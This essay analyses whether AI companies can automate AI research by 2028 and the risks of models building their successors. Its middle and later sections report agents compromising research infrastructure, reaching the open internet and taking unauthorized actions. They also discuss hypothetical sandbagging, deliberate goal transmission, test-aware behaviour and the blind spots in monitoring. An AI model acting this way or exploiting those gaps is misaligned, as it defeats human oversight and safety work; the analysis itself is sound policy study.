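Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, wasn't surprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that automating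 research would lead to superintelligence, and they expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities.

AI models might keep getting much better at carrying out research while improving only slowly at deciding what to research, because reinforcement learning requires knowing whether each attempt succeeded. A program can test a piece of code within seconds, but researchers may still disagree about a new research direction after months of work on it.

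The best reply is that models have already improved at some tasks that no simple test can grade. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, for example, newer models were more likely than older ones to suggest a better next step when a researcher had gone off course. AI companies can also make some open-ended problems checkable, as Anthropic did when it gave its agents a scored alignment problem. But people designed that score, and METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed.

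*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a different objection, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam measured the companies' agents by their time horizon, the length of task they could complete 80% of the time in real work, and compared it with what forecasters would predict for the same models. Horizons estimated from general capability scores and METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those from the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

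OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of this. If we fit a curve like METR's to the shares of two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without human intervention, their time horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. If that pace continued, the horizon would be about 23 hours in March 2028, or roughly three working days instead of fifteen weeks.

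This estimate is very crude. It uses only two points for each curve, and researchers gave their agents different tasks in October than in March. It is also strict, because an agent that needed one small correction counts as having failed, although OpenAI's target allows supervision. But these were real researchers' tasks, with unclear instructions and awkward old software, so they resemble the job OpenAI wants to automate more than METR's tasks do. Naam's objection is therefore strong. A five-month doubling time is fast, but it would still leave OpenAI's agents far short of running long projects alone by the deadline.

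Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, has raised data and computing power as possible limits on automating AI research. The internet contains a lot of finished code and many published papers, but few records of how researchers chose between ideas or which ideas they dropped. AI companies are now collecting some of that information, because when a researcher corrects an agent, the correction records what the agent got wrong. These records may teach models a good deal about everyday decisions, but they will help less with the most important ones, such as what to change in the next large model, because a company makes so few of them. Computing power could also limit progress, since an automated researcher would still have to wait for chips to run its experiments.

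Another doubt is whether agents can learn on the job. A person understands a project much better after fifteen weeks than on the first day, while an agent mostly relies on notes and summaries of its earlier work. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*), so one can accept this objection without believing that automated research is decades away.

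OpenAI will probably be able to announce an automated AI researcher by March 2028, because it controls the definition, its wording allows human supervision, and its agents are quickly getting better at carrying out research. A fully autonomous system, in the sense of one that needs no people, is much less likely by then. It would have to be good at the kinds of judgement on which models have made the least measurable progress, and METR's trend provides little evidence about those.

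### Could OpenAI decide to wait?

Whether this happens by 2028 also depends on choices that OpenAI and others have yet to make. Pachocki wrote that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He thinks the main difficulty in automating AI research is keeping people involved, not making it possible. He also expects AI progress to be limited increasingly by how confident developers are that they can monitor the models. OpenAI says that whether it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement depends partly on preserving human control.

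Restricting some models can slow research less than expected if researchers switch to others. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models, and the computing power it used for one kind of training and experiments with them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used more computing power on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

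## What risks come from models building their successors?

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models because early evidence suggested that they might be dangerously good at hacking. Such a model is dangerous whether or not it can do AI research. But when a model also helps build its successor, people are checking a smaller share of its work, and its mistakes and undesirable behaviors can affect a more capable system.

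Researchers worry that nobody will notice a mistake in the code that trains or tests the next model, that a flawed model will pass its flaws on to its successor, and that models will improve too quickly for safety work and governments to keep up. Unnoticed mistakes have already happened, but serious harm from inherited flaws or rapid progress is still a prediction.

### Mistakes that nobody catches

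Anthropic's reviewers were already skimming many pull requests in early 2026, and the bug that made Claude Code forgetful got past several reviews. Customers noticed that bug because it made the product worse, but a bug in the software that tests models is harder to notice because it can make a model look better than it is.

Suppose an agent writes a program that runs 1,000 safety tests on a new model but counts crashed tests as passed. If 300 tests crash and the model fails 140 of the other 700, the program will report a failure rate of 14%, when the true rate is probably about 20%. Staff might then trust the model with work they would otherwise have kept from it, including writing the tests for the next model.

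People have already been slow to notice when agents did something unexpected. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes agents refusing to do parts of a task, which nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. Anthropic also had to scan about 481 million transcripts (records of what its models had done) to identify four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which the models had reached the open internet, according to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026).

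None of these failures is known to have made a later model more dangerous.

A model could also do bad work on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging", holding back a little on many tasks so that no single piece of work looks suspicious. For example, a model could choose slightly bad settings for an experiment, and the researcher would probably blame the idea being tested. This risk is hypothetical, and Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from it.

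### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

AI companies use existing models to write some of the text that new models learn from, to grade the new models' answers during training, and to write the training software. A flaw can get into the next model through any of these, without any bad intention. If a model that tends to flatter people gives higher marks to flattering answers, its successor will learn to flatter more.

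In rare cases, today's models show goals or behaviour that their developers did not want. Anthropic has warned that this misalignment could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control of the models.

Whether flaws build up over successive models depends on whether developers remove them faster than models pass them on. Suppose a model misbehaves in one action in 10,000. If that rate doubles with each new model, it will reach about one in ten after ten models. If developers halve it each time, it will fall to about one in ten million. Anthropic admits that it may not be possible to build the tools needed to tell whether the rate is rising or falling.

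A model could also try to pass on its goals deliberately, for example through training data that it writes. Nobody has publicly reported a model that set out on its own to do this and succeeded. In its August risk report, Anthropic called it "very unlikely" that the models covered had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about. Part of its argument is based on experience with earlier Claude models. That experience is less reassuring when each model is much more capable than the last, and Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale as a limitation. Another limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and so behave better in them than they would elsewhere.

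Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Progress too fast for safety work and governments

Some safety work takes a fixed amount of time. If testing a model takes two months and a new model arrives every six months, developers have four months to act on the results before the next one arrives. If a new model arrives every two months, developers get the results just as the next model is finished.

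When Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Zinner found the change by comparing versions of the filing (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

Governments are moving more slowly than AI is improving. US senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI accountability bill in November 2023, and a version of it passed committee in 2024. In summer 2026, they were promising to advance a new bill after the August recess, according to MINT Lab's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). In the two years from March 2024, the length of software tasks that Claude could complete rose from about four minutes to 12 hours.

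Automated research could also speed up safety work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, and could help build defences against dangerous AI. But the company says it "cannot assume" that safety will keep pace, because more capable systems can be harder to monitor. It also admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts have the same worry.

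Agents do best when they can check their results. They can use a benchmark score to check whether they have made a model more capable, but no simple score shows whether the model will behave well when nobody is watching. If people can make only a few of the important alignment problems checkable, automation will speed up capabilities more than safety.

The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, though METR's estimate of its size is uncertain. Nobody has shown that it has caused serious harm.

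### What Anthropic's oversight figures leave out

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 of its own agents were running at a time, and that safeguards blocked roughly one action in 47,000. Monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts each week for further checks, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to human reviewers.

People could not have checked every action. If 30,000 agents each took one action a minute, they would take 1.8 million an hour, and the safeguards would block about 38 of those.

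These figures count what Anthropic's monitoring caught, so they can't show how much it missed. Suppose all 50 of the transcripts sent to people in a week contained real problems:

| Share of problems the monitoring catches (illustrative) | Problems sent to people | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 6 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 50 | 450 |

Anthropic would report the same number in all three cases. Changes over time are ambiguous too. If the safeguards later blocked only one action in 94,000, the agents might be behaving better, or they might be doing harmful things that the safeguards don't recognise.

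A company can estimate how much its monitoring misses by planting known problems and counting how many the monitoring finds. But people can plant only the kinds of problem they have thought of. Anthropic describes evaluations of its monitoring in an appendix to the risk report.

A company can also have people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If they read 3,000 and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contains a problem they would recognise. A million transcripts could still contain up to about 1,000 such problems, plus any the readers wouldn't recognise.

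Searching old transcripts can also help, as it did when Anthropic looked for evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Such a search can be very thorough, but someone first has to know what to look for.

Sometimes a safeguard isn't running at all. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons did not cover the contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic couldn't have detected this from the number of blocked messages alone, because a working filter also blocks nothing when nobody asks for anything dangerous.

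### Training pauses in the summer of 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with many more restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, tried to break into them itself, and extended its monitoring.

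Some training on Astra-class models continued between 20 July and 6 August, but most of its computing power was used to test the new safety and security measures. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence that a model is aligned throughout training.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the activity automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar system, which stops a task if the model seems to be trying to escape its test environment. The company also began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, and blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

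Anthropic had also paused some work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it temporarily stopped some training. It also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July, and briefly paused its own tests of such models.

Safety experts told Fortune that these changes were welcome but not enough. The changes are most useful against an agent that does something obviously wrong, such as attacking another computer. They are less likely to stop an agent from writing subtly bad training code, because that looks like ordinary work.

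### The threshold for automated research

AI companies have safety frameworks that link precautions to what their models can do. OpenAI restricted Astra in August under its Preparedness Framework because the model might be capable of serious hacking. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold specifically for automated research.

Zinner explains that one of the two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model in November, was close to being able to do this.

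The other is to see, or expect, two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and continuing the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough.

Anthropic compares its pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI, and with the pace it would expect now without that help. By METR's central figures, the current pace is double the earlier one but only about 1.67 times what it would be now without AI. If the threshold requires a doubling by both comparisons, Anthropic would not have reached it yet.

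METR reviewed how Anthropic's August report dealt with this risk. It agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, so models should cross it before catastrophe becomes likely. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

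On 2 November, Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra read METR's findings and thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in another amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and had not concluded that any current model met the threshold.

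Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time benchmarks show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic has not specified which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and METR was not allowed to publish the forecasts it saw.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and models. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. The policy includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

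Critics think this is too weak. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said the policy originally promised that Anthropic would stop building models if it could no longer control them and make sure they were safe. The institute published her comments under a headline saying that Anthropic had loosened the pledge so it could compete with other companies.

Outside reviews have not always been thorough, either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes itself as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its work on automated research, but had to accept heavy redactions.

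### Should the companies slow down?

Anthropic argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development so that alignment research and society can catch up. In July 2026, according to MINT Lab, 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

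Anthropic says a pause would work only if several leading developers in more than one country stopped under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. No such system exists. Anthropic expects, but does not promise, that it would slow down or pause if there were one and other leading developers did the same.

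It would be hard to verify that companies had stopped, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use chips and data centres that also have ordinary uses. A company that secretly continued while others stopped could take the lead. Anthropic points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's disarmament, but says such arrangements took decades to build. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Anthropic has understated both the risks of self-improving AI and the barriers to controlling it.

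Many opponents of a pause fear losing ground to rivals. Without reliable verification and the cooperation of countries such as China, competing nations could ignore the pause and take the lead, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. Anthropic agrees that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only helped the least cautious developers catch up. The fear of losing ground is a strong objection to one company pausing alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that developers can verify.

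Commercial pressure makes it hard to judge how sincere the companies are. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that recursive self-improvement was the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. He also found that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, except by letting in outside evaluators.

Anthropic says one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause. It would change which company leads without getting governments and other developers to decide together what to do.

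Restricting only one model may hardly slow a company's research. After OpenAI restricted Astra in August, its researchers used 17% more computing power on other models, and OpenAI's figures imply that total use for that kind of work fell by only about 2%. To slow research as a whole, a company would have to limit its total computing power, or at least what its researchers can do with it.

A short pause can help a company make its own work safer. OpenAI used its two-week pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. But two weeks gives governments almost no extra time, and rivals can keep training.

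Governments can't judge how urgent a slowdown is without knowing what is happening inside the companies. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested. Lawmakers could then read METR's full report, including the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version.
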